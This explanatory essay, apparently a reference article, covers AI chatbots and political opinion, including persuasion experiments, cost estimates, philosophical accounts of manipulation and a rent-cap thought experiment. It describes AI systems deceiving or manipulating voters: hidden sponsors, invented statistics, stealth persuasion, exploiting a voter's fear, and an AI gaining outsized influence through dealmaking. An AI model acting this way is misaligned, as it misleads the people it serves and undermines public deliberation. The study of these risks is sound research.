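# AI and political opinion: persuasion, manipulation and public deliberation

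## Why AI in politics raises a fear of manipulation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply. Voters use them to look up candidates and ballot measures. Campaigns use the same technology to argue with voters, and researchers have built versions that help groups of citizens draft statements they can agree on. People disagree about whether AI can do any of this without manipulating people. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion, its honest counterpart, offers reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject.

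Asking a chatbot how to vote is new but already common. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information, and that chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes several such voters. One, Mia Taylor, photographed her Los Angeles ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whom to vote for. Claude gave no recommendation at first, but when she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised voting for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

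Someone other than the voter always influences a chatbot's answers to political questions. In November 2024, for example, Californians voted on Proposition 33, which would have let cities and counties put rent control on more homes. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher describe a chatbot they built to answer questions about this measure and two others using only the state's official voter guide, which prints both sides' arguments. A landlords' association could put up a chatbot that looked the same but was instructed to persuade voters to reject the measure. A voter who asked whether rents would fall might never notice the difference.

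The orders would probably be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot and that users normally don't see. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its initial text, shapes the model's behavior more deeply and in every product that uses it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and this kind of training is why Taylor had to ask twice.

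What a voter can fairly expect of an AI depends on its role. A campaigner argues openly for a candidate or policy, and listeners can discount what it tells them, as they would with a leaflet. An adviser answers the voter's questions, and the voter assumes it takes no side. A hidden participant argues for something while passing as an ordinary person or a neutral tool. A mediator summarises what the members of a group think and drafts wording they might all accept. An AI can easily shift from one role to another. For example, one extra line in the system prompt turns an adviser into a hidden participant. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that someone who gained control of the systems people trust for election advice could exploit that trust in this way for mass persuasion.

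### The argument in premises

People usually voice the fear as a mood. Written out as an argument, it goes something like this:

1. A capable AI can change people's political opinions by talking with them.
2. It can do so cheaply, for millions of people, one by one.
3. The people it talks to cannot check what it tells them.
4. Whoever runs it can hide its aim.
5. A few companies or rulers choose the direction in which it pushes.
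6. Influence of this kind gets around citizens' own judgement, and nobody has the right to treat citizens that way.

So a capable AI in politics would manipulate voters, and wrong them by doing so.

Premises 1 to 5 are empirical, so experiments and reporting can support or refute them. Premise 6 contains the moral claim, and the argument depends heavily on it. Television advertising also reaches millions, few viewers check it, and rich people pay for it, yet hardly anyone would call all of it manipulation. A defender of the argument has to explain which feature of AI makes its use manipulative. The empirical premises also mostly describe what AI makes possible, so the conclusion requires that someone who controls a system wants to use it this way, which is a modest assumption in a close election.

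### How experiments test it

Most of the evidence comes from randomised experiments, which assign people to groups by chance. In October 2024, Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 California voters and randomly gave some of them BallotBot and the others the same official guide as a web page. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except the tool, so a difference in their results can be attributed to the tool. The voters with the web page were the control group, which shows what happens without the new treatment. In persuasion experiments, the control group usually has a conversation about something unrelated, or none at all. The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude between the two groups afterwards.

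Researchers often give that difference in percentage points. If 40% of the control group support a policy and 45% of those who talked with the chatbot support it, the effect is five percentage points. Many studies instead ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average shift in points on that scale. The two figures are easy to confuse. A ten-point average shift on the scale may come from many people becoming slightly less sure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that one voter in ten changed sides.

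Other studies report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average and so allow comparison between surveys with different scales. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot slipped in arguments about universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves someone from the middle of the public past about 14 people in every 100, and a shift of 0.034 moves them past about one.

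In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots information about the person they were talking to. This added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A different sample of people would have given slightly different numbers, and the method used to calculate the interval captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. If the interval included zero, the data could not rule out that the information had no effect. It doesn't include zero, so the gain is probably real, but it is tiny and gives little support to the popular fear of arguments tailored to each voter's psychology.

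### How the empirical premises stand

Chatbots change people's minds in experiments. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that recent models from four companies persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than content written by people. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places today's systems between the average person and the average professional persuader, giving more weight to their modest visible impact than to the experiments. The experimental and real-world findings are compatible, since study participants are paid to sit through the conversation.

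The claim that AI persuasion is cheap is weaker than it looks, because getting people to talk to a chatbot also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading a voter. Computing cost only about $0.05 per political conversation, but it took $199.74 of advertising on Meta's platforms to bring in 55 conversations. Across three ways of recruiting people, the total came to $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising.

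That comparison depends heavily on one assumption. Chen and colleagues counted the full effect that the chatbot had in their surveys, but only 1% of the effect that the advertisements had, the lowest figure given by any of the twelve experts they consulted. The median expert said 14%, which would put advertising at about $7 per vote and make the chatbot look expensive by comparison.

The best reason to worry more about everyday chatbots than campaign ones is that voters already come to them for advice, while campaign chatbots have to recruit voters. But people must also raise the right subject, and in the eight-week experiment they seldom did. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a company that wanted a meaningful effect would have to persuade openly, where regulators and customers can see it. An operator can hide its aim, at least for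 a while, but on this evidence it would lose most of the effect by doing so.

The premise that listeners cannot check what they hear has better support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This shows only that people do not notice errors during a conversation, not that they cannot check what they hear. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in a New York Times story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, followed some of Claude's links before he filled in his ballot. Chris Johnson of Atlanta got a recommendation from ChatGPT and admitted he was not sure everything in it was correct.

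Developers have made different choices about the political direction of their models. OpenAI instructs its models to have no political agenda, Anthropic publishes a score for the even-handedness of its models, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has stated a political aim, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Neutrality is also a choice, since someone has to decide which questions count as having two reasonable sides. People outside these companies can make such choices too, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and those developers cannot fully control what others build.

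### Influence that needs no deceit

If every chatbot told the truth and disclosed whom it was arguing for, most of the argument for fearing manipulation would no longer apply, but there would still be the objection that too much influence might end up in too few hands. Hackenburg and colleagues set out this objection, which has two versions, in their 2026 study.

One fear is that power will go to whoever can afford the most persuasive AI. Large companies, well-funded campaigns and states already spend heavily on public opinion, and a system that beats professional persuaders would give them more influence for the same money. Another is that power will go to the company that supplies the AI. If both sides of a contest use the same company's model, that company can tilt the result by deciding which positions the model will produce arguments for. Giving all users equal access would not prevent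 this.

The fear about money depends on how much more persuasive the best system is than the others, and the evidence is fairly reassuring. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds only about 1.6 percentage points of persuasive effect. They also had a small open model propose at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict what changes minds, picked the one to send. With this help, the small model persuaded about as well as GPT-4o, a far larger system from OpenAI. A rich campaign therefore cannot gain much of an advantage just by renting the biggest model. But the same finding means that fraudsters and foreign propagandists can also use highly persuasive AI, and it does little to ease the fear about suppliers.

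*Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an elite wants certain policies, a majority vote decides them, and the elite can pay to shift public opinion before the vote. When persuasion is expensive, the elite largely has to accept public opinion as it is. As the cost falls, the elite becomes able to choose what that opinion will be, and each intervention in the model either makes society more polarised or leaves it as it was. These results follow from the model's assumptions, including the strong assumption that a single elite tries to persuade the public and nobody argues back.

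There is also a reasonable case that cheap advocacy could most help the people who now have the least of it. A tenants' group that could never pay for canvassers can afford a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about small charities and grassroots activists. They add that persuasion that works by supplying information might leave citizens better informed, if the information is accurate. The fair comparison is with the political messages people would otherwise receive, many of which are selective or misleading. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, similarly notes in the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office.

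BallotBot gives this some support. Its users answered in-depth questions about the measures 18% more accurately than readers of the ordinary guide, and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. Ash and colleagues found no difference between the groups when they took a quiz without either tool a week later, and no clear effect on how people voted. The lack of a lasting difference may matter less for people who fill in their ballots at home, since they can keep the chatbot open. Another tool, CivicChats, described in the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, can argue against the user's position or ask what would change their mind. Its makers are still testing whether this improves anyone's reasoning.

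These benefits ease the worry about money more than the worry about the companies that supply AI models. The tenants' group gains nothing if the company behind its chatbot stops the model from arguing for rent control.

Honest persuasion could also make AI very influential. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the person it is persuading and itself, or whoever deployed it. Rational persuasion therefore sets a lower bound on how influential such an AI could be, and trickery could only add to that influence.

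An AI could gain political influence by arranging deals, much as a market maker earns money by standing ready to buy and sell shares and keeping the difference in price. Everyone who trades with the market maker gains too. Binder's political example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He persuaded senators to swap into assignments they valued more and gained influence by arranging the swaps, though many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI could do the same with far more people and far more possible deals. Each person would benefit from their own deal but prefer that the AI not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose the full value of their deal and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting theirs.

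Senators have votes, favours and seats to exchange, but an ordinary voter has little that a dealmaker wants, so the argument applies more directly to legislators, party officials and the heads of interest groups than to public opinion. It still means that a ban on lying would leave a large source of influence in place. Competition might help, since rival AIs would have to offer better terms, and Binder imagines a "guardian-angel AI" that compares offers on a person's behalf. But Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because a system with slightly better knowledge finds better deals and can use the gains to learn more.

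## How persuasion differs from manipulation

Whether AI bypasses citizens' judgement depends on what counts as bypassing someone's judgement, and philosophers disagree about that. They agree that giving a voter reasons she can weigh is rational persuasion, and that threatening to hurt her unless she votes a certain way is coercion. Flattery, guilt trips, exaggeration, nagging and much else that people call manipulation fall between the two.

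Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent cap, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. A tenants' group pays a firm to run a chatbot that argues for the cap. Ana, a tenant who hasn't made up her mind, talks with it. The chatbot could go about its job in at least five ways:

- (a) It says openly that it supports the cap, and gives her the main facts on both sides.
- (b) It openly supports the cap and says only true things, but leaves out whatever favours the other side, such as evidence that caps discourage building.
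- (c) It invents a statistic about how far evictions fell in another city.
- (d) It gives accurate facts but hides that the tenants' group is paying for it.
- (e) It knows from her earlier messages that she is afraid of eviction, and keeps bringing the conversation back to that fear.

### Bypassing reason or misleading it

Hardly anything that people call manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as Robert Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), though that is perhaps the most natural way to define it. Subliminal advertising would bypass reason if it worked, since a message that flashed past too quickly to notice would win votes without anyone having thought about it. But a guilt trip gives its target plenty to think about, and a voter may reason flawlessly from an invented statistic. Defining manipulation as every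 influence that isn't strictly rational is too broad. Graphic warnings about smoking might then count, and so would dressing up for a job interview.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo gives a more careful definition. On his view, a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons without damaging it, so that she does something she has no good reason to do, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This definition covers the case of the statistic. But "reasons" can mean several things: what would be best for Ana, what she should conclude from her evidence, or what would be fair to everyone in the city. These may conflict, and nobody can apply the definition without choosing among them.

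Noggle's own 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to whatever matters most for the decision, and emotions ought to fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, attention or emotions away from these ideals. Lying does this to beliefs. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, lies about Othello's wife but also stirs up suspicion and rage. If the chatbot makes Ana more frightened of eviction than her situation warrants, it does something similar. But if her landlord really is about to evict her, her fear is appropriate, and the chatbot isn't tricking her by reminding her of it.

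Philosophers who accept this account disagree about whose standards count. Noggle used the influencer's own standards, so an activist who sincerely believes a made-up statistic doesn't manipulate anyone by repeating it. Others go by the facts, so on their view the activist might be manipulating people. The question is difficult to answer for a chatbot because researchers dispute whether language models believe anything.

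Nagging is a standard counterexample, because people readily call it manipulative even though a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't tricking anyone. In 2025 Noggle replied that giving in to pressure is a mistake too, because the parent acts against their own better judgement. Manipulation would then be influence that works by inducing a mistake in what someone thinks or does. This fits the nagged parent but probably not every victim of pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Michael Klenk describes a husband who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his terrible cooking. It may well be sensible for her to eat it, in which case the pressure works without inducing a mistake.

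### Pressure and concealment

Other philosophers start from pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it anyway, to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but far from impossible, so they called this manipulation rather than coercion. Iago is the obvious counterexample, since he relies on lies and insinuation. Most defenders reply that they only claimed pressure is one way to manipulate people. That seems right, but one word then covers two rather different things. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen accepts this. He thinks manipulation has no strict definition, and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees.

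A campaign chatbot can't put much pressure on Ana, because she can close the window. A companion app can put more pressure on some users. Bengio and colleagues report that some people have developed strong emotional dependence on these apps, and such a user might find it hard to reject the app's advice about a vote for fear of disappointing it.

The best-known account in debates about technology is *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. A manipulated person may still decide quite rationally, but she is unaware of the influence. The paper compares two groups of friends of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. One group parades martinis in front of her. The other secretly agrees to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides to stay sober. Only the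 second group has manipulated her, even though it steered her towards what she herself thinks best, because she could see that the first group was trying to influence her and take that into account.

An influence isn't hidden just because people don't understand every detail of how it works. Smokers don't know the psychology behind a graphic warning, but they can guess who put it there and why. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoke, they would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, Ana doesn't need to know how a language model works, but she does need to be able to rely on ordinary assumptions, such as that something presented as a housing adviser isn't working for one side of the vote.

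The best counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden are guilt trips that everyone can see. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip. He adds the case of a woman who works in online marketing and knows exactly why she sees advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty, but still starts to doubt her plans not to have children. Susser and colleagues reply that such influence is coercion if the target couldn't resist it, and that if she could have, the decision was still her own, though made for bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a great many people misuse the word "manipulation".

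Klenk also objects that, on this account, the manipulation disappears whenever the target sees through it. If Ana spotted the sponsor's name and her neighbour didn't, the tenants' group would have manipulated only the neighbour, although it treated both women identically. The account also seems to imply that the remedy is for citizens to be more alert, even though the group is at fault. Susser and colleagues can give a fairly good answer, because they also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. The group engaged in such a practice whether or not Ana noticed. This answer doesn't solve the problem that the guilt trip poses for their account.

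### Indifference to reasons

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and choose a method of bringing that about without caring whether it shows the person any reasons there may be for it. The father wants his daughter to stay at home and picks whatever will keep her there. Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, where a speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true.

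Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. Under Noggle's account, it is hard to say what she did wrong, since voters ought to accept a good argument for a true conclusion. Klenk counts it as manipulation because the politician used the arguments only for their effect.

That verdict is hard to accept. Lawyers argue for whoever pays them, and most campaigns test their messages and keep the ones that work. The politician's voters also have little to complain about, at least if she keeps her promises. Klenk can reply that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, since parents manipulate small children and lovers manipulate each other, often harmlessly, and whether it is wrong depends on the setting. But then calling a chatbot manipulative doesn't show that anyone has done anything wrong,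 and anyone arguing that AI would wrong voters still has to show that.

Still, this account describes the training of persuasive AI better than any other. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, used one model to choose among another's replies by predicting which would change the listener's mind. This kind of selection rewards a reply for being persuasive, whether or not it gives good reasons.

### Deception, coercion and nudges

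Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false. On the hidden-influence account, nearly all deception is manipulation, but people can also manipulate with the truth, for instance by dwelling on an unimportant fact until it seems important. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulation produces false beliefs without deceiving anybody. The one-sided chatbot may be an example if Ana comes away thinking that no serious economist opposes the cap, even though it never told her so. Researchers who study persuasive AI sometimes use simpler distinctions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making. That is a little too strong, since someone who believes an invented statistic may still reason clearly.

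Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. A landlord who threatened to evict any tenant who voted for the cap would be coercing them, and the tenants would know exactly why they had voted as they did. Susser and colleagues write that people feel used when they are coerced and played when they are manipulated.

Nudges are harder to classify as persuasion or manipulation. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding anything or much changing the incentives. For example, patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, though the two descriptions mean the same. A chatbot that discusses the rent cap has to put one fact first, and some people conclude that steering is unavoidable and therefore innocent.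 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. Nutrition labels are not hidden and don't exploit a weakness. Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota's attempt to shame residents who didn't pay their taxes by telling residents that 90% of them did. The figure was true, but the state's purpose may have been hidden. A chatbot would be doing much the same thing if it casually mentioned how many of Ana's neighbours support the cap.

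### Can software manipulate without intending to?

On several of these accounts, manipulation requires someone acting with a purpose. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it, and Noggle originally defined manipulation as a kind of attempt. But software that tests thousands of messages and keeps those that win votes for a candidate could easily end up using guilt trips that no one at the campaign thought of.

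One response is that this isn't manipulation, since nobody intended it. Another is that software manipulates only in a loose sense, or does something merely like manipulation. Both preserve the definition, but the voter is no better off when the influence on her is unintended. Philosophers already had doubts about whether manipulation by people requires intention. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. They feel guilty, and it seems fair to call the presents manipulative, but she doesn't consciously intend to make anyone feel guilty.

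On Klenk's account, manipulation requires an aim and a lack of care, and software that optimises for votes arguably has both. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents a version based on what a design does. A website can have the function of steering people even if no designer or company intended the result.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls an AI's statement manipulative, regardless of intent, if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those of having the relevant information and time to think. He also argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily do. His definition rightly focuses on the effect on the voter. But to apply it, a tester has to know how Ana would vote if she were well informed, and well-informed people disagree about rent caps. The test is much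 easier to apply to a question with a known answer, such as when the polls close.

Auditors also have a practical reason to leave intention out, because a transcript does not reveal what a system intended. For this reason, *ASSERT* (2026), a method for checking AI systems, defines deception in conversation as a material misrepresentation, measured against facts that the auditors fix in advance.

The people behind a chatbot can still be to blame for what it does. In the rent-cap case, they are the developer that trained the model, the firm that operates the chatbot, and the tenants' group that hired the firm. If the group orders the firm to conceal who is paying, both are responsible for the concealment. If the model makes up a statistic unprompted, the group may be innocent, but the firm put an unchecked system in front of voters, and the developer may have trained the model to be persuasive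 while knowing that it makes things up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a standard that fits such cases, under which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from manipulating people. A strict requirement of intention would excuse all three, which is a good reason to reject it for AI.

### Trusting others and thinking for oneself

Ana cannot count evictions across a whole city or run her own study of rents, so she has to rely on other people for nearly everything that bears on the vote. If that made her less than independent, nobody would be independent. The sensible ideal is epistemic autonomy, the ability to form and revise beliefs through one's own reasoning, including reasoning about whom to trust. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about autonomy in general, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous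 person is "part author" of their life. Such a person accepts influence from others but still treats their own reasons as decisive.

Relying on testimony is fine as long as Ana has some grounds for her trust and could withdraw it. She might trust a housing official because the official has been right before and would get in trouble for lying. Concealing the sponsor takes those grounds away, because she can't allow for an interest she doesn't know about. A false premise misleads her later, when she reasons well from it and reaches a wrong conclusion.

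The number of claims can be a problem even when every claim is true. A chatbot can produce more claims in ten minutes than a voter could check in a week, and she may end up judging its case by how many there are. Habit is also a threat, even when nobody does anything wrong. If the chatbot is usually right about recipes and tax forms, she may start asking it how to vote without asking for its reasons. Bengio and colleagues expect that AI systems could gain influence as people rely on them more for advice.

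*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a companion paper, describes damage to autonomy as a deeper harm of online manipulation than any loss of money. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. She argues that manipulation usually leaves the choice with the target, and that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily refuse all of it, since courtship would hardly survive without some. But people can lose autonomy without losing the power to choose. If Ana wants cheaper housing and bases her vote on an invented figure, her vote may well work against that goal. Accepting a little manipulation in courtship also doesn't commit anyone to accepting it from a political campaign.

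Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems justified. The common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation that strong enough reasons can outweigh. A campaign will rarely have reasons that strong, and it can't justify manipulation just by citing the good its policy would do. Many people also object to being manipulated for their own good, and Ana is supposed to decide for herself whether the cap would benefit her.

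### What elections need as well

Susser and colleagues argue that autonomy matters more in politics than in shopping, and that threats to it in politics call for a stronger response. But an election can go wrong even if every voter keeps her own judgement, because voters decide together and need to be able to answer each other.

Political persuasion is easier to answer when it is public. If a tenants' group buys a television advertisement supporting a rent cap, the landlords' association can see it and reply. A hundred thousand private chatbot conversations are much harder to answer. The chatbot could assure tenants that the cap will transform their lives and assure small landlords that they will barely notice it, and perhaps nobody would ever compare the two claims.

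Voters also need speakers they can hold to account. They can vote out a candidate who misleads them but not a chatbot, so a named person or organisation has to answer for what it says. The political theorist Keith Dowding goes further, arguing that persuaders in a democracy must not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to accept a reason, so with AI the rule would have to apply to the sponsor. Even then it may be too strict. Much of politics is building coalitions among people with different reasons, and a tenants' group should be free to tell landlords that a rent cap would make their income more predictable.

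Finally, the other side needs a fair chance. The landlords need not get equal airtime, but they should have some practical way to reach the same voters. The political scientist William Riker wrote about politicians who win without changing anyone's mind, by "structuring the world so you can win", for example by redrawing electoral districts. A company that let its model produce arguments for the cap but not against it would be doing nearly the same thing.

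### Where the accounts disagree about the rent cap

Applied to the five chatbots, the accounts give these answers to the question of whether Ana has been manipulated:

| Account | (a) Open, balanced | (b) Open, one-sided | (c) Invented statistic | (d) Hidden sponsor | (e) Fear of eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of reason (Renzo) | No | Yes, if the campaign leaves facts out to lead her astray | Yes, if someone intends it | Yes, if the aim is to stop her weighing the sponsor's interest | Yes, if the aim is to make fear crowd out better reasons |
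| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Only if the campaign itself thinks the missing facts matter | Yes, if someone knows it is false | Yes, if the aim is to win trust it doesn't deserve | Only if the campaign thinks the fear exceeds the real risk |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | Possibly, if it wears her down |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, if she knows that it argues for one side | Yes, if someone intends it | Yes | Only if she can't tell what it is doing |
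| Indifference (Klenk) | Only if the campaign chose balance purely because it works | Yes, if it chose the facts purely for effect | Yes, if nobody cared whether it gave her real reasons | Not because of the hiding alone | Yes, if it chose the fear purely for effect |
| Effect on the voter (Tarsney) | No, unless it leads her away from her informed choice | Only if the missing facts would change her choice | Only if the truth would change her choice | Only if knowing the sponsor would change her choice | Only if calm reflection would change her choice |

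The accounts of manipulation come closest to agreement on the invented statistic. But those that require intention don't clearly count it as manipulation if the model made up the figure on its own. In Tarsney's terms, the figure may be deceptive even when it isn't manipulative, because it can give Ana a false belief without changing her vote.

The accounts differ most on whether a chatbot manipulates people when it says only true things but leaves out relevant facts. If manipulation has to be hidden, the chatbot does nothing worse than a leaflet does. Under Noggle's definition, the answer depends on what the campaign thinks of the facts it left out, so the same words manipulate Ana if the campaign is cynical but not if it is sincere. For Klenk, it depends on how the campaign chose its facts, and for Tarsney, on how the missing facts would have affected her vote. A developer who wanted to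 train a model to avoid manipulation would therefore have to train it differently under each account.

In court, each lawyer presents only one side, and nobody objects because everyone knows what lawyers do and the other lawyer gets to speak. One-sided argument from a chatbot seems acceptable on the same two conditions, that Ana knows it is a campaigner and that she is likely to hear from the landlords too. If she has gone to it for neutral advice, the same true statements mislead her about what kind of help she is getting. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can then call this manipulation too, at least if someone set out to exploit her mistake.

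Researchers who build tests for manipulation still have to choose a definition, and their definitions differ. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in people's judgement, often covertly, and treats influence that people don't notice as the most dangerous kind. *CogManip* (2026) lists fifteen strategies, including false pressure and coercion, which a person may notice at once. A chatbot that openly exaggerated Ana's danger of eviction could fail a test built on that list. If it mentioned only real dangers, it could bring them up repeatedly without misrepresenting anything in *ASSERT*'s sense. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the tactics a model uses separately from their effect on people.

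Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and tell it apart from legitimate influence. This disagreement makes manipulation harder to prevent. Training a model to be truthful requires a decision about what counts as true, and can backfire by rewarding deceptions that are harder to catch. Training it to respect people's autonomy means choosing between what they want now and what they would want after reflection. Software that monitors conversations for manipulation also needs a definition of it. Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that responsible development depends on getting the concept right. But Sunstein thinks that, at least for the law, an approximate definition would be enough if it picked out the forms most in need of regulation.

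## Two experiments on voters: candidates and policy issues

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two sets of experiments in which AI argued about politics with tens of thousands of people. The chatbots argued for candidates in real elections in one set and about policies in the other. Both teams checked the AI's claims, so the results give some idea of whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

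### Arguing for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants first rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. About half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the rest picked a personal quality, such as integrity. All of them wrote a few sentences about why their choice mattered and how the candidates compared on it. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o received these answers, searched the web where necessary, and exchanged three rounds of messages with each participant. The researchers randomly assigned it to argue for Harris or Trump and told it to be respectful and fact-based.

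Afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot leaned 2.9 points further towards Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris one. In 2025 the team ran similar experiments before the Canadian federal election, with chatbots supporting Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and before the Polish presidential election, with chatbots supporting Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. In both countries the gap between the two groups was about ten points.

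| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups (points out of 100) | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

None of these experiments had a control group that talked about something other than politics. Each gap therefore combines the effects of chatbots pushing opinion in opposite directions, so the effect of a single chatbot was smaller than the gap.

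The chatbots moved opponents of their candidate more than supporters. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Voting intentions moved less. When Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 after a conversation with the pro-Trump one. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The chatbots had a larger effect, but participants were paid to spend several minutes talking with them.

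Opinions on a less familiar question moved much further. Lin and colleagues ran another experiment, with about 500 people, on a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts to legalise and regulate some psychedelic drugs. It had a proper control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Compared with that group, strong opponents of the measure were 14.8 points more favourable after a chatbot argued for it, and strong supporters were 5.6 points less favourable after a chatbot argued against it. Among people with less extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure were 23 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. A likely reason is that few people knew much about the measure, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. If so, AI could matter more in referendums and local races than in presidential elections.

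It is less clear how long the effects last. More than a month later, 84% of the US participants answered the questions again, and Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the original shift remained. They based this estimate on whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from where they began. This is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because how much people moved was not randomized. A direct comparison of the two groups suggests that about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference survived, but the data are also consistent with no lasting effect. Lin and colleagues correctly reply that such a small effect is hard to detect with a sample of this size, but this also leaves the claim of lasting change uncertain.

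### Facts, and which side got them wrong

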